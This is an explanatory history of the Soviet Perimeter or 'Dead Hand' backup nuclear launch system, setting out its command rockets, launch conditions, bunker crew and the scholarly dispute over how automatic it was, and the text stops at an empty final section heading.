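# What the Soviet Perimeter or "Dead Hand" system was, according to David Hoffman and Valery Yarynich

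## Why the Soviet Union wanted a launch order that could survive its leaders

Perimeter (*Perimetr* in Russian) is a Soviet, now Russian, backup system for sending a launch order to nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. It went on combat duty in January 1985. A small crew in a deep bunker can send the order, and rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads broadcast it as they fly over the country. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications officer who worked on the system and described it in his book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003), and David Hoffman, an American journalist who drew on Yarynich for his history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

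The nickname "Dead Hand," which Hoffman uses in his title, can mean either Perimeter itself or a fully automatic version with no crew. Hoffman says Soviet planners drew up the automatic version and then backed away from it. He has used the nickname both ways.

### The fear of decapitation

A decapitating strike is a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off, before they can order retaliation. Counting missiles does not reveal how vulnerable a country is to such a strike, because a missile that survives undamaged in a hardened silo is useless if its crew never receives an order to fire. Soviet crews could not have fired without one. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that in peacetime the system was "physically incapable of executing a launch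 order". He cites one Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and estimated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. To hit any of those targets, the surviving launchers would have had to receive a launch order.

Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, argues in *Mad Fiction* (2014) that either superpower could have killed the other's decision makers or cut their links to the forces, and that both governments kept this secret. According to Blair, American presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch if they lost contact with Washington. Soviet leaders would not give such authority in advance, because it went against a political culture that kept control at the top. This made the Soviet leadership a better target, and the Soviet Union needed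 another way to send a launch order after its leaders were gone.

In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman traced the fear to American actions. In 1980 President Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet political leadership a target, and Hoffman said officials then leaked that part so that Moscow would know. NATO was also preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Hoffman went through the agendas of the Military Industrial Commission, a high-level Soviet body for weapons programs, for the third quarter of 1983. He found about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on the plan for a missile shield that President Reagan had announced that March.

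PD-59 and the Pershing missiles could have made Perimeter more urgent, but they did not start it. Engineers began work on its command rockets in 1974, six years before PD-59 and nine before the Pershings arrived. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, on Hoffman's website, says Soviet leaders feared decapitation "from Brezhnev's day onwards". That fits the 1974 date better, since Leonid Brezhnev had by then led the country for a decade. There may also have been a more practical reason, related to how the Soviet Union planned to respond to an attack.

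### How an order normally reached the missiles

Yarynich describes the ordinary launch sequence as a series of separate steps:

1. The preliminary command switches equipment and crews from watch duty to combat duty. It launches nothing.
2. The top leadership gives its permission.
3. The direct command goes out to the missiles, carrying the code that unblocks them.
4. Equipment in the launcher checks the code automatically, and the launch goes ahead only if the code is valid.

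The second step was a conference call. Podvig describes a dedicated secure network, Kavkaz, that would connect the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff, the military's central command body. If they agreed to launch, they would transmit their authorization from portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". Outsiders do not know exactly whose agreement the system required, but Podvig thinks it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. The designers set a numerical standard for the probability of an unauthorized launch, which was to be about the same as that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

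In the mid-1970s, the first step happened on its own in an accident that Yarynich recounts in his book. A technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to the roughly thirty command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which runs the land-based missiles. One division obeyed and raised its readiness, while the rest recognized the order as a mistake. The order did not bring any missile closer to being unblocked.

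Podvig uses "preliminary command" for a more consequential step than Yarynich does. He describes it as a combination of Yarynich's permission and direct command. It needs the national leadership's approval, and it makes a launch physically possible without ordering one. Below, "preliminary command" has Yarynich's meaning, and Podvig's version is called the leadership's authorization.

The main network for carrying launch orders to the land-based missiles was Signal-A. Yarynich reports that it could deliver an order within about 30 seconds, but that its own designers doubted it would keep working through a nuclear attack. Their doubt is understandable, because orders normally passed down a chain of command posts, from the General Staff to the Rocket Forces and on to armies, divisions and regiments. An attacker would know that breaking this chain could keep many missiles from launching. *The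 Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book edited by Podvig, places the parts of the command system among the first targets of any attack. Perimeter's rockets would bypass the chain by broadcasting straight to the silos.

### Fire on warning, or absorb the attack first

Under launch on warning, a country fires as soon as its satellites and radars report incoming missiles, without waiting for an explosion. A network that needs 30 seconds is fast enough if the order leaves before the first warhead lands. This gets around decapitation, because the leaders are still alive to give the order and the communication lines still work. However, they must decide within minutes, using data from sensors that may be wrong.

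Soviet sensors were wrong fairly often. On January 13, 1978, the commander of an early-warning radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode as a demonstration for a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. This sent an alarm about a missile attack from China to every senior command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated warheads were due. On September 26, 1983, the new early-warning satellites reported several launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw nothing on the visual display to confirm them and reported a false alarm. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The United States also had a series of false warnings in June 1980, which Podvig set out to reconstruct in *Nuclear weapons, AI,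 and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

Experts disagree about what the Soviet leadership planned to do with a warning of attack, and how close any of the Soviet alarms came to disaster depends on the answer. Yarynich and Blair both say that the two superpowers planned to fire on warning. Blair argues that neither country could risk waiting out an attack with such fragile communications, so the Soviets followed the United States in adopting a policy he calls "accident-prone". He also argues that doubts about retaliation of any kind left both sides ready to strike first in a crisis.

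Podvig disagrees about the Soviet half of this. He says that a high-level commission, set up in the late 1960s to settle a dispute between missile design bureaus, considered launch on warning and rejected it. The commission instead recommended absorbing the attack and retaliating with the remaining forces. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes this as the main Soviet plan from the early 1970s. Podvig gives two reasons for the choice. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union could wait and still retaliate. Soviet radars were also on Soviet territory and would detect incoming warheads too late for anyone to make a considered decision. Satellites could confirm an attack, but by Podvig's estimate they did not add useful time.

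His best evidence is a pair of handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov wrote them in a copy of the Russian edition of Podvig's book, correcting its terms. Podvig translated them on his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). Russian planners distinguished three kinds of strike:

- *Vstrechnyy udar* comes before any warhead has hit. This is what English speakers call launch on warning.
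- *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* comes after the first explosions, while the attack is still going on.
- *Otvetnyy udar* comes after the country has ridden out the attack.

Khromov called the last of these the primary option. He wrote that under the middle one, the order could go out only after nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Western writers have often translated the middle term as "launch on warning", which Podvig now considers a mistake. His own book seems to have made the same mistake, since the 2001 chapter names launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine.

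That older chapter is weaker evidence for Yarynich's view than it appears. According to its notes, there was almost no public information about the Russian command system, and the description came from Blair's work, with some details from articles by Yarynich. Blair had also learned key details about Perimeter from Yarynich. The three sources that appear to agree on launch on warning may therefore have drawn heavily on one another. Podvig's case also relies heavily on the comments of one well-placed official, Khromov. But Khromov was writing specifically to correct this point, and the argument from geography does not depend on his memory. For the 1970s, Podvig's account is more convincing.

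Yarynich's and Podvig's accounts differ less for the 1980s. Early in the decade the Soviet Union began an expensive program to make retaliation possible while an attack was still under way. It hardened the R-36M2 missile and its electronics, and added a black coating that apparently helped the missile fly through a mushroom cloud. Podvig also accepts that the command system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, although he thinks the leadership would have found it extremely risky. Yarynich may have been describing what the forces could do and Podvig what they were meant to do. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker guessing.

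Perimeter's purpose depends on which account is right. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union had committed itself around 1970 to giving the launch order after nuclear weapons had begun to explode on its territory, quite possibly on Moscow. It then needed a command system that would work in those conditions, which would explain why work on the command rockets began in 1974. If Yarynich is right, Perimeter was more of an alternative to a hasty decision. A leader facing an uncertain alarm could switch the system on and leave the decision to the bunker crew, who would act only if certain conditions were met. Hoffman gives much the same explanation, saying that the leader would not have to "press the button" in those six or ten minutes because he could pass the decision on. The two purposes are compatible, and on either account a false alarm becomes less dangerous if the leadership has an option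 besides firing or giving up the chance to fire.

### What Yarynich and Hoffman could know

Yarynich worked on the command systems of the Soviet nuclear forces. He died in December 2012, and West Hawaii Today printed a tribute by Hoffman. According to the tribute, Yarynich served in the first Soviet division of intercontinental missiles, at a base cut out of the forest north of Kirov, and was on duty during the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1983 he spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel inside a mountain in the Urals, trying to send a radio signal out through the rock. The site, code-named Grot, was to become a command post for the Rocket Forces, and he proved that the radio would work. The next year his superiors sent him to fix Perimeter, and he visited its bunkers. He then moved to a think tank in the General Staff, where he used computer models to study how much deterrence depended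 on command systems.

Yarynich is a first-hand witness to the communications equipment, the procedures and the state of Perimeter just before it entered service. He is a less direct witness to the decisions of the early 1970s because, as a communications colonel, he was not present when the Politburo discussed nuclear strategy. He had also come to fear an accidental launch, and he campaigned for both countries to take their missiles off high alert and share what they knew about command and control. A picture of two powers ready to fire on a warning supports that campaign. The picture may still be accurate, but this is a reason to trust him more on how the machinery worked than on what the leaders intended.

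Hoffman covered the Reagan White House for *The Washington Post* and later spent six years as its Moscow bureau chief. He relied on Yarynich, whom he interviewed and names in the book, for his account of Perimeter, and on documents for Soviet policy more widely. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk he gave in October 2009, he drew the book largely from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a missile designer who joined the staff of the party's Central Committee in 1974 and kept detailed notebooks on weapons and arms talks. Katayev had placed half of his archive at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, and Hoffman arranged for the other half to be moved there from Russia, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009) recounts.

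Katayev's papers fill twenty boxes. Porfirenko (2007), in *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*, lists diaries, drafts for summit meetings and some material on strategic command and control. Katayev's job at the Central Committee included overseeing submarine missiles, but he did not specialize in command systems. Hoffman has described the collection as unsystematic, with some items fragmentary or in draft.

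Where Hoffman and Yarynich agree about how Perimeter worked, both accounts rely mostly on Yarynich. Hoffman adds a reporter's questioning and knowledge of what Soviet leaders were worried about at the time. An independent check on Yarynich has to come from Soviet documents or from other people who worked on the system.

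## Building and testing the command rockets, from 1974

On August 30, 1974, the Soviet government ordered work on Perimeter's command rocket, which was meant to deliver the launch order when Signal-A could not.

Two design bureaus did most of the work. Yuzhnoye, in Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine, supplied the missile under its chief designer, Vladimir Utkin. A bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute, later called Impuls, supplied the radio equipment. Rocket Forces experts call General Varfolomei Korobushin, a deputy chief of staff of the force, the father of the system.

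### From the decree to combat duty

Yuzhnoye adapted its existing MR-UR-100 missile, which Western analysts called the SS-17. The silo-based missile was about 22.5 meters long and weighed 71 tons with its fuel, according to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet rocketry. The bureau produced a draft design for a command version in December 1975 and another in 1977. The second draft probably reflects the designers' move from the original MR-UR-100 to an improved version, which began flight tests in 1977. Perimeter went on duty with the resulting command rocket, the 15A11.

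Many of the technical details come from Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, an anonymous article that reads like a translation from Russian. The article is careless. It gives Yarynich's first name as Vladimir and dates the signing of the START-1 arms treaty to 1995 instead of 1991. Its part numbers and test sites are specific enough to be useful, but they should be checked against other sources where possible.

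Sources disagree on the date of the first launch. Yarynich puts it in December 1978, while Military Review gives December 26, 1979, for the first successful launch, in which the rocket carried a dummy load in place of its transmitter. Both dates could be right if an earlier attempt had failed, but it seems more likely that they refer to the same launch and one source has the wrong year. The later date is slightly more plausible because the improved MR-UR-100 was still in flight tests in 1979 and Yarynich, who would normally be the better witness, did not join the project until 1984.

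The early flights tested whether the transmitter section could stay on its planned path. In later flights, the rocket's radio signal launched real missiles, which engineers had fitted with extra antennas and receivers. Other teams tested whether the equipment could withstand the effects of nuclear explosions, working at a physics institute in Kharkov, the weapons laboratory in Arzamas and the Novaya Zemlya nuclear test site. According to Military Review, it withstood more than the defense ministry had asked for.

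Flight tests ended in March 1982, but Perimeter did not go on combat duty until January 1985. The rocket had to work together with the bunkers, the links from the bunkers to the rockets, and the receivers at the missile silos, and in 1984 these parts evidently did not work together. That year Yarynich's superiors sent him to fix Perimeter. Their choice of a communications specialist suggests that the problem was in the ground network and not in Utkin's missile.

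### How a command rocket works

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a buried low-frequency antenna that transmits the launch order from a bunker to rocket sites up to 600 miles away. Low-frequency signals work for this because they travel along the ground and can reach a buried receiver. The rocket's equipment records the order, and the rocket then launches automatically.

The 15A11 command rocket had to be able to launch from a silo that might already have been through a nuclear attack. A ballistic missile needs an exact heading before it takes off, and a nearby explosion can shift the whole silo. The 15A11 therefore had its own aiming system, with an automatic gyrocompass and an optical instrument. These worked out the heading when the missile first went on alert and held it in memory, even through a nuclear strike on the launcher, so nobody had to come and realign the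 rocket.

After the engines burn out, the transmitter section coasts along a high arc and has to keep a constant orientation while it continuously broadcasts the order. Military Review gives the peak of the test trajectory as "about 4000 m", over a distance of 4,500 kilometers. No ballistic missile could fly that far at that height, so the figure must be 4,000 kilometers.

The height is useful because most radio signals travel in straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks them. From 4,000 kilometers up, a transmitter has a clear line to everything within about 5,800 kilometers of the point beneath it. One rocket above the middle of the Soviet Union could have transmitted to every missile field in the country. A rocket on this path would stay up for more than 45 minutes. Blair gives a flight time of 30 minutes, which would fit a lower path.

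On the ground, receivers pick up the signal and pass it directly to the launch equipment. The broadcast includes the codes that unblock the missiles, so a missile can take off without further human action, even if everyone at its own command post is dead. The Rocket Forces eventually installed receivers at all their launchers and command posts. Blair says that the mobile missiles on trucks could also be launched this way.

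Nobody seriously disputes that this part of the system is fully automatic. Whether the crew in the bunker has to decide to send the order is a separate question. Blair says little about the difference in his article. He mentions a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and calls the rest of the apparatus totally automated.

### Reaching submarines and bombers

The original decree covered only a command rocket for the land-based missiles. The government later asked the designers to extend the system to missile submarines, long-range bombers and naval aircraft, which were harder to reach. Aircraft move around, and a submerged submarine cannot pick up an ordinary radio signal because seawater absorbs it within a very short distance. Only very low frequencies get through, to a depth of some tens of meters, and sending them takes antennas hundreds of meters long or more, far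 too large for the nose of a missile.

Military Review reports that, to solve this problem, the main command posts of the navy and the air force were given their own Perimeter receivers. When a post picked up the rocket's signal, it would relay the order through its own channels, which for the navy meant transmitters that could reach submerged submarines.

The relay brought back some of the weakness that Perimeter was supposed to remove, because submarines still depended on a fixed command post and a large transmitter surviving the attack, while silos could receive their orders directly from the command rockets. Blair noted in 1993 that Russia was still building deep command posts in the Urals with hardened antennas for ordering submerged submarines to retaliate.

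### The test of November 13, 1984

Two months before Perimeter went on duty, the Soviet military rehearsed the whole sequence. Blair reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

The General Staff began the test from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent a coded message to a radio station in the Moscow military district, authorizing the station to issue a launch order on its own. The station then sent the order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site near the lower Volga. The rocket took off and relayed the order from space to an SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, in a silo in Kazakhstan. About 40 minutes after the command rocket's launch, the SS-18 flew to the test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

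Military Review says the command rocket that flew was the 15A11, but Blair says it was a version of the SS-20, a smaller missile that travels on a truck. Blair is almost certainly right. The 15A11 was a silo missile, and RussianSpaceWeb lists its test launches at Tyuratam, the Baikonur site in Kazakhstan, not at Kapustin Yar. American satellite photographs also suggest it was the SS-20. So the best-known test of Perimeter probably used its mobile rocket, not the one that went on duty that January.

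American intelligence tracked both launches. Blair writes that the test seemed unremarkable at the time, and Smith (2009), in the post *The Dead Hand*, calls it "soon forgotten", which is probably too dismissive of the American analysts. The CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Activity 1 October–31 December 1984 Summary Report 26* (1985), a top-secret survey of satellite photographs, covers a missile at Kapustin Yar that analysts had labeled the KY-14. They judged it to be a standard SS-20 with a "communications-related payload" instead of a weapon. They counted six launches in 1984, three in the last quarter.

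Two of those three launched three minutes apart. The third flew alone and is the most likely match for Blair's test, but the match is uncertain because censors blacked out the dates before releasing the report.

The analysts would have had little trouble guessing what such a rocket was for, since the United States had kept communications rockets since the 1960s. The report's list of abbreviations even includes one for "emergency rocket communications". At Barnaul in Siberia, the analysts also found a building 49 meters wide and 24 meters high, much like buildings at three other Rocket Forces sites. They thought it hid a command silo, but could not tell whether the silo would serve one division or a network for the whole country.

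American analysts therefore knew within three months of the test that the Soviet Union was flying command rockets. It is much less clear whether they knew about the bunker crew or the conditions under which it could act. The report covers only mobile missiles, so it leaves out the SS-18 launch, and it contains no evidence that anyone had connected the two flights.

### A slow order

Yarynich says Perimeter's main weakness is that the order takes 35 to 40 minutes to reach the farthest missiles, which makes the system at least 70 times slower than Signal-A.

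The delay matters because the bunker crew is supposed to send the order only after nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory. An American land-based missile takes about half an hour to reach Russia, so even one launched at the moment of the first explosion could hit a silo before the launch order arrived there. Silos that had survived the first wave might not survive the next, and Yarynich concluded that the retaliation might be small.

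The Soviet military's own estimate for its surviving mobile launchers implied that even a small retaliation could be terrible, but it did not cover how many launchers would still be intact 40 minutes later. Perimeter could make an attacker less confident of escaping retaliation altogether, without guaranteeing the full-scale response that Soviet planners would have wanted.

The 40-minute gap between the two launches in the 1984 test is close to Yarynich's figure but only weakly supports it. Kapustin Yar is only about 1,300 kilometers from Baikonur, where Military Review places the SS-18, so a rising rocket would have had a clear line to the silo within a few minutes. Either the procedure took most of the 40 minutes or the testers built in a pause.

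### The mobile rockets

It made sense to put command rockets on trucks because silos cannot move, and an attacker who found the few that held command rockets could aim at them first.

The first mobile version was Gorn ("Horn"), which used the SS-20. Military Review treats it as unconfirmed and names one unit as having it, the 249th missile regiment at Polotsk in Belarus. The American report makes Gorn's existence much more credible. It describes the same combination of missile and payload, and it lists two SS-20 bases at Polotsk, although it does not place any command rockets there. Gorn cannot have lasted beyond 1991, because by then the Soviet Union had destroyed all its SS-20s under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

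Sirena ("Siren") replaced it and uses the Topol, a larger truck-mounted missile that Western analysts call the SS-25. It went on duty in December 1990 with a regiment of the 8th missile division, near Kirov. Military Review calls the upgraded system "Perimeter-RC". Blair's 1993 account fits this timing, since he places the command rockets both in SS-17 silos and on mobile SS-25 launchers. The silo rockets left duty in June 1995 under START-1.

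Sirena is therefore the only one of the three that could still be in service. It is based on an old missile, the Topol. By 2025 Russia had replaced nearly all of its nuclear-armed Topols with the newer Yars, and a command rocket becomes harder to maintain when it shares no parts with the rest of the force. Russia plans to replace Sirena with an updated version, Sirena-M. In 2025 and 2026 there was no reliable public account of how many Sirena rockets remained on duty or when the new ones would take over.

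## What had to happen before the bunker crew could order a launch

After a decapitating strike, the command rockets would take off only if the crew of the radio command center, Perimeter's super-hardened bunker, sent the order. Yarynich's book gives three conditions for sending it, all of which had to hold at once:

- The top leadership had sent the crew a preliminary authorization, a coded signal that handed them the launch decision.
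- The crew had completely lost contact with the leadership.
- Several kinds of sensor had picked up reliable signs of nuclear explosions.

Yarynich adds that the system cannot prepare the order without the crew, and that it resets if the sensors do not confirm any explosions. Perimeter is semi-automatic in that machines gather the evidence and relay the order, but even after the conditions are met, nothing launches unless the crew decides to send it.

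In his interview with Daily Kos, Hoffman described the same conditions as a checklist that the duty officers would go through. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists them too, and adds that the command center would use its own authorizing codes. Both accounts rely partly on Yarynich, so they do not confirm his independently. Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich for *Wired*, counts four checks in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), but two of them concern whether the line to the General Staff still works.

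Two other Soviet insiders support parts of the list. One is General Korobushin, the "father" of Perimeter, whose 1992 interview appears in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. When asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin replied that it was not switched on and would be only in a crisis. He said the triggers were light, radioactivity and overpressure (the jump in air pressure from a blast). An earthquake would shake a seismic sensor but produce no radioactivity or blast wave, so requiring several kinds of evidence makes a natural false trigger unlikely. Korobushin's account of the crew is very different from Yarynich's, which makes his agreement on these points more valuable.

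Khromov, in his notes on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, also makes explosions on the country's territory a condition for the launch order. He wrote that the leadership would decide on a response and prepare it before the first impacts. He was describing retaliation in general, so the bunker crew seems to have worked under the same rule about explosions as the leaders.

### Four cases

The conditions are easiest to follow through examples.

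| What happens | Crew authorized? | Contact lost? | Explosions? | Can the crew launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm that the leaders take seriously | Yes | No | No | No |
| A real attack that the leaders survive, still in contact | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An attack that kills the leaders after they authorize the crew | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attack that kills the leaders before they authorize the crew | No | Yes | Yes | No |

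According to Korobushin, the satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar could confirm the missiles' path about 14 minutes before impact. If the satellites had falsely reported American missiles in 1986, as they did in 1983, and the leaders had believed the report, they could have authorized the crew and waited. After half an hour without explosions, the system would have reset. A telephone failure during the alarm would not have changed the result, because there would still have been no explosions.

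If the attack is real but the leaders survive and can still communicate, the decision stays with them. The 2001 chapter says the central command center can also launch the command rockets, so the leaders could use Perimeter as a backup channel for their own order. They could also decide not to retaliate. Podvig, citing an interview with Khromov, writes that Soviet leaders might have let a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, go unanswered, assuming it was an accident.

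The crew can launch only if the leaders have given the authorization and an attack then kills them or cuts them off. The crew cannot tell from the loss of contact alone whether the leaders are dead. They might be alive in a shelter with no working line, having decided against retaliation. Podvig's version of this condition offers some protection, because the crew must have lost contact with the General Staff's central command post as well as the leadership.

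The conditions also do not require the crew to know who attacked, or how heavily. If the leaders had already authorized the crew, a single warhead that hit Moscow by accident, or one that came from China, might satisfy all of them. The leaders could have chosen to treat one explosion as an accident, but in the bunker that choice would fall to a few people with nobody to consult.

In the last case, Perimeter fails against the kind of attack that Soviet leaders most feared, because they would have had only the few minutes of the Pershing missiles' flight to recognize the attack and authorize the crew. Konstantin Chernenko, who was General Secretary when Perimeter went on duty in January 1985, was bedridden for most of his time in office, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that draws on Hoffman's book.

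Soviet planners could get around this by having the leader authorize the crew early. The 2001 chapter says Perimeter was unusual in that a leader could activate it before anyone had detected an attack. It adds that planners assumed a serious crisis would almost certainly precede a nuclear strike, giving the leader time to act. But the authorization might then stand for days or weeks, during which only the other two conditions and the crew themselves could prevent a launch.

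It is also unclear what would have counted as a crisis. Katayev, who took part in Korobushin's interview, said his department at the Central Committee had considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty overnight. There is no sign that the leadership would have applied so loose a standard to Perimeter, but if it had, a rule that the system comes on "only during a crisis" could have allowed it to stay on for years.

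### The bunker and the people in it

Hoffman usually speaks of three duty officers, though he told Daily Kos "three or four". He said they were in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. His 2012 tribute to Yarynich in West Hawaii Today mentions spherical bunkers in the plural, so there was probably more than one. Beudot says the bunkers were nicknamed *shariki*, from the Russian for a small sphere.

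Beudot, citing Hoffman's book, also puts the command bunker in the Ural Mountains, but this conflicts with what Hoffman said in the interview. Moscow is the more likely location for 1985. Blair, quoted in a reader's comment on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, describes hardened radio stations near Moscow that could launch the command rockets remotely, and a newer site in the Urals that made up for their growing vulnerability. The Urals site was still a waterlogged tunnel when Yarynich worked there in late 1983.

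A more important disagreement is over who would make the decision. Hirst (2011), *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a review of Hoffman's book, quotes him as calling the crew "relatively junior duty officers". Yarynich's book instead describes officials of about deputy-minister rank, selected in advance, who would move into the bunker during a crisis. This matters because a deputy minister is more used to political decisions and to arguing with superiors than a junior officer, who has spent his career learning to carry out orders.

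The two accounts could describe different stages, with duty officers running the bunker in peacetime and senior officials joining them in a crisis. Thompson seems to allow for this when he writes, in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Doomsday Machine* (2009), that the power to launch would pass to "whoever was manning the system at that moment". But this explanation is a guess, and Hoffman's usual description does not include the officials. The difference is odd because Yarynich was Hoffman's main source on Perimeter. Either Yarynich described the crew differently in conversation, or Hoffman left the officials out. If an attack came without a crisis first, the officials would not have had time to arrive, and the duty officers would have been on their own in both accounts.

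### Giving the leaders an alternative to firing

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. Thompson's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* quotes him as saying, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." A leader who can pass on the decision has less reason to launch on warning.

Thompson thought the Soviets built Perimeter partly for this reason, and The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes him as writing that they "also built the system to deter themselves". This would help explain why they kept it secret. Hoffman and Yarynich both considered the secrecy a dangerous mistake, because a system the Americans had never heard of could not deter them. But it could still calm Soviet leaders, who were the only people who needed to know about it for that purpose. Hoffman told Daily Kos that he had no proof of the real reason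 for the secrecy, but suspected the Soviets were afraid that the United States would target the system if it found out.

The benefit is larger if the leaders planned to fire on warning, as Yarynich says, than if they already meant to wait, as Podvig says. Either way, they had to trust the backup, and a leader who knew how slowly Perimeter's order would reach the missiles could still have preferred to fire at once.

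Making the decision easier may also lead leaders to take it more often. Podvig points out that the leadership's authorization is not a launch order, so the threshold for giving it is "not prohibitively high". Leaders might give it on an alarm that they would otherwise have ignored. Yarynich's argument is convincing for a short false alarm, which does little harm because the system resets when nothing explodes. His argument is weaker for a long crisis in which the leaders leave the authorization in place, because an accidental explosion and a loss of communications could then leave the crew free to launch.

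### The automatic version

Hoffman told Daily Kos that Soviet planners also drew up plans for a completely automatic system with no crew, and in that interview he uses "Dead Hand" only for this version. In his book, as Hirst quotes it, computers would have stored the data on the attack and then ordered "the retaliation without human control". Hoffman says the planners backed off because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers, so they added what he calls a "human firewall".

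*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a somewhat different design. A leader would activate Perimeter on the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set time. This is a dead man's switch, in which the leader must remain able to cancel the launch and his silence counts as evidence that he is dead. According to the chapter, the planners rejected the design because they might be unable to stop the countdown. In a false alarm, a broken communication line could then have started a nuclear war. Under Yarynich's conditions, a broken line does nothing unless there are also nuclear explosions.

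A Soviet document confirms that senior officials discussed an automatic system. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's department for the military industry, wrote an internal paper on how to make the strategic forces more effective. Podvig posted a copy on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces and translated the key sentence. Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The top command would activate the system in a crisis, and Belyakov added in parentheses that the adversary would be notified. Podvig compares this with *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's film in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because its builders kept it secret.

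The memo is valuable because it does not depend on Yarynich's memory. It is strong evidence that no automatic system was running in 1985, since Belyakov would hardly have complained about the neglect of a system already in use. It gives less support to Hoffman's explanation that the planners found full automation too dangerous, because Belyakov wrote that others had neglected the proposal, not that they had studied and rejected it. The memo also shows that a senior official still wanted full automation in the year Perimeter went on duty, even though the planners had turned it down.

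Even Belyakov's version required somebody at the top to decide to switch it on. It would have removed the later decision in the bunker, after the attack, when those who had switched it on might be dead.

In 2006 Podvig wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system, and told a reader that Perimeter "did not and does not" have an automatic response. In 2026 he wrote instead that the command system could in principle have worked automatically in the 1980s, but that the Soviets did not operate it that way. The memo fits both versions. It is good evidence of how the Soviets ran the system but poor evidence of what the equipment could do, so it does little to confirm or refute a retired general's later claim that an upgraded command post has an automatic mode.

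### How much of a check the crew was

Podvig doubts that the crew made much difference. If the rule is to launch once a set of conditions is met, he asks, does it matter whether an officer sees a red light and turns a key or the signal goes straight to the key's circuit? On this view, whoever wrote the rule had already made the decision, and the officer only carries it out.

Hoffman shares some of this doubt. In a passage that Beudot quotes, he writes that the crew, "if well drilled, would naturally push the button". Yarynich saw the crew as a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse, since retaliation would be pointless with half the world already destroyed. But when Thompson (2009) asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." He did not rule out launching, but his answer suggests he would not have done so automatically.

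The best evidence that Soviet crews could use their own judgment is the mistaken preliminary command of the mid-1970s, which all but one missile division recognized as an error. Podvig himself cites it in the same post where he makes his objection.

The bunker crew would have found it much harder to do the same. Beudot, again following Hoffman's book, says that the officers who did not obey the mistaken order either did nothing or called headquarters to ask whether it was genuine. The bunker crew would be deciding because headquarters no longer answered. The officers in the 1970s also received their order in peacetime, with no other sign of an attack, while the crew would have sensor readings of nuclear explosions and an authorization from their leaders. The one division that got it wrong raised only its own readiness, but a mistaken order from the bunker would go out to every missile field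 in the country.

The episode therefore answers only part of Podvig's objection. It shows that officers can notice when an order doesn't fit what they know, so the crew's value depends on what other information they have. In 1983, Petrov could compare the satellite alarm with a visual display. If the bunker crew could see the readings from each kind of sensor, they might notice that the seismic data showed an explosion and the radiation data did not. If they had only a red light, they could do little more than trust it. Podvig wrote in 2025 that no outsider knows how much autonomy the crew would have had.

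If Yarynich is right that the system cannot prepare the order without the crew, then no order goes out if the crew hesitates, argues or refuses, even if its members know very little. In automatic mode, the missiles would launch unless someone managed to intervene. The crew is therefore a real safeguard, though probably a weak one, because its members have trained for years to follow the checklist.

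Podvig thinks people should worry more about an earlier step, when officers assess the early-warning data and the leadership decides whether to authorize the bunker crew. Machines already do much of that assessment. If the officers and leaders simply accept the machines' assessment, they can authorize the crew on a false alarm without making much of a decision themselves.

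## How Perimeter became known, and the dispute over how automatic it is, 1993 to 2026

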